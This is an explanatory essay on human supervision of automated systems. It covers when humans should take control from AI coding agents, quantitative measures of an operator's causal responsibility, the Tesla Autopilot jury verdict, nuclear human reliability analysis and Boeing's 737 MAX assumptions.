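
*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive allocation to AI agents. It models a project that either an AI agent or a human can direct. When the human is in charge, the AI still makes suggestions, and the human decides how much effort to spend checking them. The human costs more but makes the work more reliable.

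The model's central idea is that errors may come in clusters, because an agent's mistake can corrupt the information it uses next. Yan and colleagues distinguish false claims about the project from invalid actions. In one real session, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had located it. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already inspected code containing that step.

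In the version they simulate, the rate of errors is, in simplified form,

error rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × effect of past errors

Checking effort runs from 0 to 1, and the effect of each past error fades with time. The baseline error rate is 0.6 per unit of time. With no checking, a new error immediately adds about 0.5 to the rate, but only about 0.1 of this remains one time unit later. With a checking effort of 0.9, the immediate increase is 0.05. Checking cannot remove the baseline, so some errors occur however careful the human is.

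The supervisor observes the quality of the project, the time, who is in control and the record of past errors. From these, the supervisor chooses what work to do and how much to check while in control, and how urgently to hand control over in either direction. The supervisor sets only the rate of switching, not its exact moment: a rate of 2 means an average wait of half a time unit. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergencies that need an immediate override. The aim is to maximise a score:

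score = value of the project − running costs − handover costs − penalty for instability

The penalty grows with unpredictable changes in quality, including sudden losses caused by errors. A program learned a policy by trial and error in the simulation, using a record of past errors that gave more weight to recent ones. Yan and colleagues compared it with the same kind of program without this record, with leaving one party in control throughout, and with an approximately optimal policy that had full information about the simulation. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

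| Policy | Score when the AI starts in control | Score when the human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with memory of when errors occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without this memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Human always in control | | −96.0 |

The learned policy tended to bring in the human after a cluster of errors and to return control to the AI as their effect faded. It came close to the approximate optimum. Without the memory, however, the flexible policy did worse than one that started with the human in control and never switched. The ability to switch helps only if the supervisor has good information about when to do it.

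The best division of labour varied greatly with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 46% of the time. Halving the effect of past errors reduced this share to 1%, and increasing the effect by half raised it to 74%. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its original value reduced human control from 76% of the time to 14% and increased the average number of errors per project from 5.1 to 6.2. The policy with the best score therefore results in more errors when people are expensive, and whether an employer should accept those errors depends on who suffers the consequences.

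Yan and colleagues used real data only to test whether past errors help predict later ones. They examined 163 sessions of coding agents on five software projects. They fitted their models to some of the sessions and tested the predictions on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. Knowing the history improved predictions of when errors would occur. The improvement, spread evenly over the 52 errors, roughly equals giving each one 21% more probability. History also helped predict failures in a separate set of 950 runs on test tasks.

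The evidence is weaker than it looks from these totals. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed another error in the same session. An earlier test on 26 of the sessions was inconclusive, and the researchers explored the data before enlarging the test. Errors could also cluster without one causing the next, because a difficult task could produce several independently. Correcting the first would then not prevent the others. The statistical comparison accounted for some differences between sessions but could not measure every source of difficulty.

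The records also do not show what happens when a human takes over. Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens the effect of past errors, partly because other experiments found that good feedback helps AI models repair code. They also assume that the supervisor sees every error immediately, but the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden defects. A supervisor who misses most of a cluster of errors would see few errors and, under this policy, leave the agent in control.

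## Can the operator's share of responsibility be measured?

A supervisor who leaves an AI agent in control may still have to answer for its mistakes. This role responsibility can be much larger than the supervisor's causal responsibility, which is their actual influence on the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to calculate causal responsibility so that designers and regulators could see the gap before they give someone the job.

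Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, give several reasons for the gap. An employer may give an operator a duty without the authority to carry it out. An operator who has the authority may be unable to use it well because nobody can follow how the machine reaches its decisions. Even an operator with both authority and understanding may make little difference if the machine is so good at the task that overruling it is rarely sensible. A calculation might reveal this last problem, which would not be apparent from a job description.

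### Dividing up the uncertainty

The calculation uses entropy, the same measure of uncertainty in bits that Sheridan applied to operators' knowledge. If Z is the action that the human and machine together carry out, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible action. If a system accepts half of all items and rejects the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If it accepts 99% of them, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because an observer who always guessed "accept" would seldom be wrong.

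Now suppose the observer learns everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended, which we can call Y. The observer can then predict the action better, and the uncertainty falls to H(Z|Y), the average entropy that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise arises between the machine's output and the final action, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

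operator's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share of responsibility ranges from 0, when the machine's output fully determines the action, to 1, when the output is unrelated to the action. Z stands for the action, such as firing a weapon or flushing a tank, and does not include any harm that follows.

In a simple example, an operator reviews a machine's recommendations, half to accept and half to reject. If the operator always follows the machine, an observer who knows the recommendation also knows the action, so the operator's share is zero. If the operator departs from the recommendation at random 10% of the time, the observer's remaining uncertainty about the action is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The actions are still evenly split, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the operator's share is 47%.

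| How often the operator departs from the machine at random | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| Always | 0% |

The operator's share of responsibility differs from the proportion of decisions that the operator changed. Under the formula, an operator who departs from half the recommendations, as someone tossing a coin would, has full causal responsibility. An operator who reverses every recommendation has none, because the machine's output still predicts the action perfectly.

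The formula also counts random reversals as influence. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly between acceptances and rejections. An operator who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time. An operator who reverses 10% of its recommendations at random is right only 82% of the time, while an expert who reverses exactly the wrong ones is always right. The formula gives both of them a 47% share of responsibility.

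A measure of influence can reasonably assign a high share to an operator who performs badly, since a reckless driver influences a car's path at least as much as a careful one. But an employer cannot take a high share as evidence of useful supervision.

### Weapons that classify their own targets

Douer and Meyer demonstrated the model on a simplified autonomous weapon. The machine classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. The operator has separate information, for example from a different kind of sensor, and always makes the final decision. The machine and the operator are both imperfect detectors in the sense of signal detection theory. The operator is ideally rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and demands less evidence before attacking when the machine has classified the object as a target.

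In the main example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. The operator's share of responsibility is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. An operator who is more than three times as sensitive as the machine has nearly all the responsibility.

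When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share of responsibility is 40–60% if their sensitivity is high and 60–80% if it is low. The share is larger when sensitivity is low because the operator has little reason to change a decision based on a poor machine's output.

The operator's share also rises when the operator and the designers disagree about the costs of errors. A commander may care more about sparing civilians than the designers did when they set the machine's threshold. In the example with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the operator's and the machine's thresholds for evidence differ more than tenfold. The operator then relies less on the machine, although it is the better detector.

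Douer and Meyer concluded that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". They proposed using their measure to estimate how meaningful human control is, assuming that such control requires at least some causal responsibility. Their calculation supports the warning, since even an ideal operator with full authority can have almost no influence. However, a high share of responsibility doesn't establish that control is meaningful, because an operator who decides by tossing a coin also has a high share.

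The model also gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or fires unless the operator objects (level 6). It ignores time and assumes that the operator always reaches a decision, so it cannot represent a distracted operator.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators may not weigh a machine's advice as an ideal operator would. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. On each trial, the student judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the two groups overlapped. A green or red square showed a machine's verdict.

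The groups overlapped a great deal for half the students, which made those students less accurate inspectors, and overlapped less for the other half. Every student worked with two machines, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. They practiced with each machine for 50 trials, and the researchers calculated the measured share from the next 50. The researchers also asked the students to rate how much they felt they had contributed, from 1 to 7.

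| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 69% correct | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | 87% correct | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | 69% correct | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | 87% correct | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far too low when less accurate students used the better machine. An ideal inspector in their position would overrule the machine in fewer than 2% of trials, which gives a 12% share of the responsibility. They overruled it much more often, and Douer and Meyer found that the students overestimated their own ability. Even with the machine's help, their decisions were less accurate (sensitivity 2.0) than the machine's alone (2.3), so the additional causal responsibility they took on made the results worse.

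A second experiment tested the effect of disagreement about costs. Thirty less accurate students used two machines with the same high sensitivity. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs, while the other's was so low that it flagged 65% of intact items as defective. The model predicted that the students' share would rise from 12% with the suitable threshold to 73% with the low one. The actual share rose from 43% to 85%, and felt responsibility rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

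Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the model's predictions and at 0.94 with felt responsibility. The model therefore ranks situations well, but its figures can be inaccurate. In the condition where it predicted 12%, the students' share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. A regulator who relied on that prediction would greatly underestimate how much people interfere with a machine that is better than they are.

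The students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. They also rated another person's responsibility in the same situation much like their own. Both results come mainly from engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, and nobody suffered any harm that they could be blamed for.

### A false alarm in a dairy

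People may judge responsibility differently when an employer has lost money. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

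Each container empties nearly five times a day, so an alert is correct about 99.975% of the time. The operator can walk to the container and look inside, but the 15-minute delay costs the factory 750 shekels. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Operators often fill the containers themselves, and they estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether one was empty.

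Suppose an alert sounds and the operator believes that the container still holds milk. False alerts are so rare that there is still a 99.775% chance that it is empty. The expected cost of flushing it is 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels, while the expected cost of checking is 0.99775 × 750, or about 748. The operator should therefore flush the container. On these figures, checking would be worthwhile only if the operator remembered correctly about 99.8% of the time. A rational operator always follows the alert and so has no share of the responsibility.

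Douer and colleagues then described several incidents to five employees. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a container of milk that the shift supervisor, who was out of the room, had filled half an hour earlier. A control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker assigned full or nearly full responsibility. In another incident, the operator went to check a suspicious alert that turned out to be correct. The shift supervisor, finance chief and production worker, who had blamed the operator for trusting the false alert, also held the operator responsible for the delay caused by checking the correct one.

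Douer and colleagues regard answers from so few people as anecdotal. They interpret the pattern as a tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, but the students in the laboratory experiments did not show this tendency.

The shift supervisor had a reason to blame the operator, who could have called him or her before flushing. The model leaves out this option, since its operator can only flush or go to look. Calling about every alert would not have been worthwhile, because at the factory's rate of 50 shekels per minute of delay, a one-minute call costs far more than the average loss of about 1.3 shekels from obeying an alert without asking. But a container normally lasts four hours, so someone who knew that this one had been full half an hour earlier would have known that the alert was almost certainly false. The 90% figure for an operator's memory is an average, and the information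 can be much better in a particular case.

### Did the operator's action decide the outcome?

An earlier measure does apply to a particular case. Psychologists have used the counterfactual pivotality model to study how people assign responsibility within groups. An action is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. The model gives each person a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action pivotal. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority whether to release a faulty product. If two vote for release and one against, each vote for release is pivotal, so N is 0 and both of those reviewers have a responsibility of 1. If all three vote for release, one of the others would have to change sides before any single vote mattered, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of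 one half.

The dairy operator's action was pivotal, because the milk would have been saved if nobody had pressed the button. The pivotality model therefore gives the operator a responsibility of 1, while Douer and Meyer's formula gives zero. Both results are correct, because pivotality measures whether a different action would have saved this milk, and the formula measures how much the operator adds, over many alerts, to what the sensor has already determined.

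Douer and Meyer did not use pivotality in design because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, while a designer has to consider many possible events that have not happened yet. Pivotality is also deterministic, and it is better suited to people who can replace one another than to a human and a machine that depend on each other's information.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also starts from alternative actions. It models human and AI decisions as chains of cause and effect, and grades how blameworthy an action is relative to another the person could have taken. The grade accounts for the expected burden of each alternative. An operator who could have prevented an error only through an extremely burdensome check would then deserve less blame than one who could have prevented it by glancing at a screen.

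Douer and Meyer (2023) later addressed single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They acknowledge that their original measure cannot be calculated for one event, because one action has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. If the machine acted without the human, as when a car brakes by itself, they set the human's contribution to zero. If the human made the final choice, they propose two other measures.

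One concerns the information behind the decision. The analyst works out what an ideal operator would have believed from the machine's output alone, from the operator's own evidence alone, and from both together. Then

operator's share of the information = D_M / (D_M + D_O)

where D_M is the distance between the combined belief and the belief based on the machine alone, and D_O is its distance from the belief based on the operator's evidence alone. The distance is zero when two beliefs are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common.

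In one example, a machine reports a fault, but the operator's own evidence strongly suggests there is none. The probability of a fault would be 72% based on the machine's report alone, 1% based on the operator's evidence alone, and 8% based on both. The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's, so the operator contributed 79% of the information, even though the machine is generally the better detector.

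The other measure grades how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action)

The operator in the example dismissed a report of a fault that turned out to be real. At the time, dismissing it had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. The decision therefore has a reasonableness of 1, the highest possible, despite the bad result. By the same reasoning, obeying the dairy's false alert was fully reasonable, at least on the figures Douer and colleagues used.

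Judging a decision by what the operator knew is fairer than judging it by its result. But the calculated reasonableness of an inferior choice depends on the units used for the payoffs. If the operator in the example had acted on the report, the reasonableness would have been e^(−16), or practically zero. Counting the same payoffs in tens of points would raise it to e^(−1.6), or about 20%, and counting them in hundreds would raise it to about 85%. The measure has a definite meaning only if someone first sets a scale, for example from how competent operators choose between close alternatives.

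An investigator would also have to express the operator's evidence as a number. This is easy when the evidence is a rectangle on a screen, but much harder when it is a supervisor's vague feeling that a container ought to be full.

### How a jury divided the blame

Courts have to assign responsibility for single events without such numbers. Under the traditional rule that Douer and Meyer describe, a claimant receives full damages if they show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Under comparative negligence, the court divides responsibility among the parties.

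In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned shares of responsibility for a crash to a driver and the maker of his car's automated driving system. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019. Autopilot assists with driving, but the driver has to keep supervising it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It struck a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

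The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla (Reuters, 2025). McGee had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant.

Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). After the verdict, the company asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it, arguing that it went against Florida law and common sense. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three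 times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology news site 快科技 (2026). The 67–33 division could therefore still change or lose its effect.

The jury's percentages differ from Douer and Meyer's share, which measures drivers' average influence. Calculating that share would require data on how drivers behave over many journeys with Autopilot, and it could be close to zero if they rarely depart from what the system does. The jury had to judge one driver who was looking for a phone instead of watching the road. Low average influence would not excuse him, since he had a duty to watch for the rare occasion when the system needed correcting.

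The jury also judged choices Tesla had made years before the crash. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the main claims that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and that the car did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. The Washington Post's *Tesla ordered to pay $243 million in damages* (2025) reports that the jurors partly blamed the technology for enabling McGee to look away and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

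The formula's shares for the operator and the machine need not add up to 100%, unlike the percentages a jury assigns, so a share of 47% for the operator does not leave 53% for the machine. An analyst could reverse the formula to find the machine's share, by measuring how much uncertainty about the action remains once the operator's choice is known, but the result would be zero whenever the operator has the final say. Much of the influence belongs to both, since the machine shapes a decision that the human then makes, and the human's share includes only what cannot be predicted from the machine's output.

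Legal consequences do not follow the percentages closely either. Tesla bore a third of the responsibility but owed $243 million, more than the victims' entire compensation, because the total included punitive damages, which are meant to punish. According to Marquette Law School, if McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most US states with the same percentages.

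Modellers can fairly object that nobody can check how the jurors arrived at 67% and that another jury might have chosen 50%. Douer and Meyer offer their measures as evidence for courts, not as a replacement for the court's judgment. Such evidence could have been relevant in Florida. If data showed that drivers using a certain system almost never correct it in time, a jury might conclude that the manufacturer should have expected this and designed the system differently. The data would then count against the manufacturer without clearing a careless driver.

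### Omissions and rare rescues

Supervisors often cause harm by doing nothing, and the formula deals poorly with inaction. An operator who carefully checks every recommendation and rightly agrees with all of them has a share of zero, but so does one who approves them all without looking, because their actions are identical.

Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Suppose a bank employee ignores every warning, making them all useless. The employee's action is then always the same, so there is no uncertainty about it to begin with. The original formula gives no answer in this case because it requires dividing zero by zero.

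The formula also assigns a small share to operators who rarely intervene, however important their interventions are. Suppose a machine's decisions are evenly split between two options and it makes one disastrous error in 10,000. An operator who catches every such error has a share of only 0.15%, even though every disaster would happen without the operator. An operator who reverses one decision in ten at random has a share of 47%. Entropy depends on how often the operator changes the action, not on the consequences. A designer could calculate the share for dangerous situations alone, but would need to know how the machine and operator behave in them.

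Averages can also mislead because the model assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. If an operator follows the machine for the first half of a shift and then, exhausted, decides at random in the second, the share is zero in the first half and 100% in the second, an average of 50%. But an analyst who pools the whole shift would find that the operator departed from the machine 25% of the time and calculate a share of 81%. Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles. That works when people are learning a stable task, but the result may never settle if the developer keeps updating the machine.

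The predicted shares also depend on the assumption that the operator knows how reliable the machine is. In the dairy, obeying a doubtful alert is rational because only about one alert in 4,000 is false. An operator who has never seen that figure but remembers the last ruined container may sensibly want to check. If managers have the figure and do not pass it on, they are partly responsible for the delay that checking causes.

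The formula does not represent managers and designers separately. Their decisions appear only as fixed features of the machine, such as its accuracy and its threshold, although these features largely determine the operator's share. In the second laboratory experiment, changing the machine's threshold raised the predicted share from 12% to 73% with no change in the students' abilities. In the dairy, the control system could have recorded when someone last filled each container and flagged an alert that came half an hour later as doubtful. This might have saved the milk, although the operator's share would still have been zero.

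## Can models of operators be tested when the failures that matter are rare?

To calculate an operator's share of responsibility in an emergency, a designer needs data on how operators behave in emergencies, and there is very little. Suppose an analyst claims that operators fail at a certain emergency task less than once in 1,000 attempts. To support this with 95% confidence, the analyst would have to observe about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If 100 plants each had such an emergency once in ten years, observing that many attempts would take 300 years.

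Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, concluded that because serious failures are rare, designers must rely on predictive models, but that this rarity also makes the models hard to check. Mitchell reported that some researchers had stopped trying to predict performance in numbers and instead described operators' tasks in enough detail to design displays and aids. Such descriptions are little help to engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, because they need a probability for each possible failure, including human error.

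### How human reliability analysis produces a number

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person fails at a given task on a given occasion, called the human error probability. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* sets out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst breaks a job into steps, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. Each step has a basic error probability, which the analyst multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress.

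Suppose an operator's basic probability of setting a valve wrongly is 0.003, and stress multiplies this by five, to 0.015. A colleague then checks the valve. If the colleague is just as likely to fail but works independently, the chance that both fail is 0.015 × 0.015, or about 0.0002. But the colleague may have had the same training or assume the operator got it right. THERP therefore has five levels of dependence, which raise the probability of a second failure after a first one. In the table, N is the probability that the checker would fail independently, here 0.015.

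| Dependence | Formula for the checker's failure | Chance that the checker fails too | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.4% | 0.10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 16% | 0.23% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 51% | 0.76% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.5% |

With moderate dependence, the chance that the operator and the checker both fail is about ten times what it would be if they were independent. However careful the checker is, the formula never gives less than a one-in-seven chance of missing the operator's error. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement, and changing it from low to high makes the estimated chance of a joint failure about eight times as large.

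Swain and Guttmann drew on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and the military, and on artificial experiments and expert opinion. They thought the resulting probabilities were adequate for comparing equipment or procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". This claim is modest because a comparison can be right even if every probability is too low by the same factor, whereas an estimate of how often a reactor will have an accident would then be wrong.

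Analysts can count the errors people make in setting valves because the task is common, but people seldom have to diagnose an unfamiliar combination of faults, so analysts have little data on how often they get it wrong. This supports the National Research Council's 1983 objection that human reliability analysis was weakest where engineers most needed it.

### Analysts' predictions and crews' performance at Halden

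Three decades later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results of a large test of such methods, the *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how licensed crews would perform in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway. The teams produced 14 analyses, most of them with different methods, and estimated the probability of failure for 15 actions.

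Fourteen crews faced two kinds of accident involving the steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In one, a tube burst and reactor water leaked into the steam system. In the other, the steam generators lost that separate supply. Each accident had a simple and a complex version. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand. The assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw any results, and the laboratory's staff analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions.

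The complex versions were much harder. All 14 crews identified and isolated the leaking steam generator in the simple version, but seven did not when the radiation readings that help to reveal such a leak also failed.

Although the analysts had detailed descriptions of the actions, their estimates for the same action varied widely. Even with the highest and lowest estimates for each action removed, they typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and 10 or slightly more for the lost water supply. Many estimates for the hardest actions were too low. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, gave a failure probability of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed. The team had assumed that crews would understand the situation once they were following the right procedure, but crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they worked through the steps.

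Analysts also made the opposite mistake. If the steam generators lose their water, the crew must eventually cool the reactor by releasing hot water from it and pumping in cold, which is called "bleed and feed". Under the procedure, crews were to start this when the water in two of the three steam generators fell below a certain level. In the complex version, two of the three level readings were false and would never fall that far. Seven of the ten crews with usable results did not start bleed and feed before the steam generators were dry.

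Most teams modeled dependence as THERP does, so they expected these crews' first failure to make a second more likely. But all seven crews started bleed and feed before the reactor core would have been damaged. Once the steam generators were dry, the false readings stayed flat at different levels, which made it easier to see that the instruments were wrong. THERP's formulas can only raise the probability of a second failure, so they cannot represent a situation that becomes clearer with time. Seven successes are still limited evidence against any one estimate. One team's prediction of a 31% chance of failure was probably too pessimistic, but if it was right, seven crews in a row would succeed about 7% of the time.

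A model could also have correctly predicted that three crews would start in time but been wrong about why. Two of them started because the reactor pressure had risen, which the procedure also treated as a reason to start. They had caused the rise themselves, one by starting emergency water injection early and the other by failing to reduce the pressure in the steam generators. The third crew recognised the false readings, but had more time because it had been slow with an earlier step.

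The small number of crews limited what the comparison could show about easier actions. If none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's statistical method gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.13 for the failure probability. Predictions of one failure in 1,000 and one in ten are then both consistent with the evidence. By contrast, when seven of ten crews fail, the upper end of the range is only about twice the lower end. The experiment could therefore show that an estimate was far too optimistic, but could not confirm a very low estimate.

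For this reason the NRC gave more weight to how well the analysts ranked the actions by difficulty and explained what made them difficult. Taken together, the analyses put the four hardest actions in the burst-tube scenarios in the right order. Methods in which analysts described how a crew might go wrong often predicted what crews did, but offered no reliable way to turn those descriptions into probabilities. The descriptions were more dependable than the probabilities, which partly supports researchers who prefer to study operators qualitatively.

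No method was consistently the most accurate or consistently conservative, so regulators could not assume that a simple method would at least overestimate the risk. The NRC also could not fully separate a method's weaknesses from those of the people who used it. To address this, a smaller follow-up study in the United States had several teams apply the same method.

### What US nuclear regulators use now

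The NRC's earlier simplified method, SPAR-H, resembles THERP. According to the NRC's guidance, the analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. The analyst then rates the conditions that affect performance, adjusts the error probability and finally accounts for dependence.

NRC staff have since developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA) because, according to the NRC, people had begun to apply human reliability analysis to situations that existing methods did not cover. The agency uses risk assessments to review requests to change a plant's licence and to judge how serious an incident or an inspector's finding is, so an error probability can affect what a plant's owner is allowed to do.

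Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, describes a trial in which NRC staff used the new method to recalculate the probabilities of several of the human failures that contribute most to the estimated risk of nuclear plants. They then calculated how the new probabilities would change the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. In two hypothetical cases, they also examined how the new probabilities could lead to different regulatory decisions. They recommended improvements to the method and its guidance. Such a trial shows how much the results depend on the choice of method, but not which method better predicts what crews do.

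The NRC also maintains a database of human error for the method, and in July 2025 it released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*. Much of the data comes from simulators of conventional reactors. Crews of newer, more automated plants will do a different job, so their error rates may differ.

A language model can now carry out the analysis. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 invent burst-tube scenarios and analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA, and two experts in the method reviewed the results. Experts can judge whether an analysis follows the method, but checking its probabilities would require comparing them with the performance of real crews.

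### From the laboratory to the working plant

Participants at the Sarasota workshop found existing models of supervision disappointing and also considered where researchers should test better ones. Sheridan and Hennessy order the possible settings by complexity.

| Setting | What researchers can test there | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | General strategies for solving problems, and the layout of displays | People may not take an artificial task seriously |
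| Simple simulation | How people form a mental model, and mathematical descriptions of their behaviour | It may leave out interactions that matter in the plant |
| Full simulator | How whole crews handle staged faults with realistic equipment | Each crew's actions change what happens next, so no two runs are alike |
| Working plant | Operators' real goals, shortcuts and constraints | Researchers cannot arrange a failure or repeat one |

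The workshop participants wanted researchers to move back and forth between the laboratory, the simulator and the plant. For example, observers in a plant might notice that operators stick to a mistaken diagnosis. A laboratory experiment could isolate possible causes, a simulator could show whether they also affect trained crews, and the final test of any remedy would take place in the plant. Sheridan and Hennessy insist that laboratory results alone should never determine a design. They prefer to install a flexible system in a working plant, monitor it closely and revise it before releasing it for full use.

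The choice of participants matters as much as the equipment. Henk Stassen, a member of the workshop, estimated that people typically need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop an operator's usual strategies, though 10 to 20 hours may be enough for simple monitoring. The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments on responsibility practised with each machine for only 50 trials. Their results may describe how beginners respond to a machine's advice better than how people who have worked with it for years do.

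Experienced operators pose a different problem, because habits from their own control room can interfere with their use of a new one. A new display may do badly in a test only because it is unfamiliar. The workshop participants knew of no experimental design that fully solved this. Even the Halden simulator differed from the crews' own plant. It had screens instead of conventional panels, which caused no obvious difficulty in the scenario with false level readings. The crews were also one person short, which added to their workload.

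Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that they would otherwise wait decades to see. But Sheridan and Hennessy point out that staging a rare event makes it no longer rare, which may change how people behave. Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be. The operator in the earlier example, for whom a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, does best with a criterion that catches 75% of failures when a failure is present in one check in 1,000. In a simulator session where a failure is present in one check in ten, the best criterion is much looser, and the same operator catches 99%. A researcher who applied the simulator result to the plant would expect 1% of failures to go unnoticed instead of 25%.

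A model can help correct this bias. The researcher could measure the operator's sensitivity in the simulator, take the base rate from the plant's records and use both to calculate the detection rate in the plant. This works only if operators are as sensitive on a quiet night as in a one-hour test and adjust their criterion as the theory predicts. The limits of vigilance that Bainbridge described make the first assumption doubtful.

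The bias is probably smaller for diagnosis than for detection. The Halden crews already knew that the steam generators were losing water and expected trouble, but most did not work out in time which readings were false. A prepared crew's failure to handle a fault is good reason to worry about unprepared crews, but its success is weaker evidence that they would cope.

Working plants could provide more evidence if they recorded more than accidents. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted control systems to log operators' errors and recoveries. People correct most of their errors before harm results, so such a log would grow much faster than a list of accidents. Analysts could use it to check a model's predictions about the early stages of an emergency, such as how often operators misread an instrument and how soon they notice. They would learn much less from it about the final stages, which few crews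 ever reach.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots that was badly wrong. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counteract this, software called MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from this sensor activated MCAS soon after take-off, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

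According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assessed this danger on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the extra force on the control column and follow the memorised emergency procedure. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

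The four assumptions contain no figures, but they imply that both the delay and the probability of failure are close to zero. On this basis, Boeing classified unintended activation of the software as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for the equipment, the procedures and the pilots' training.

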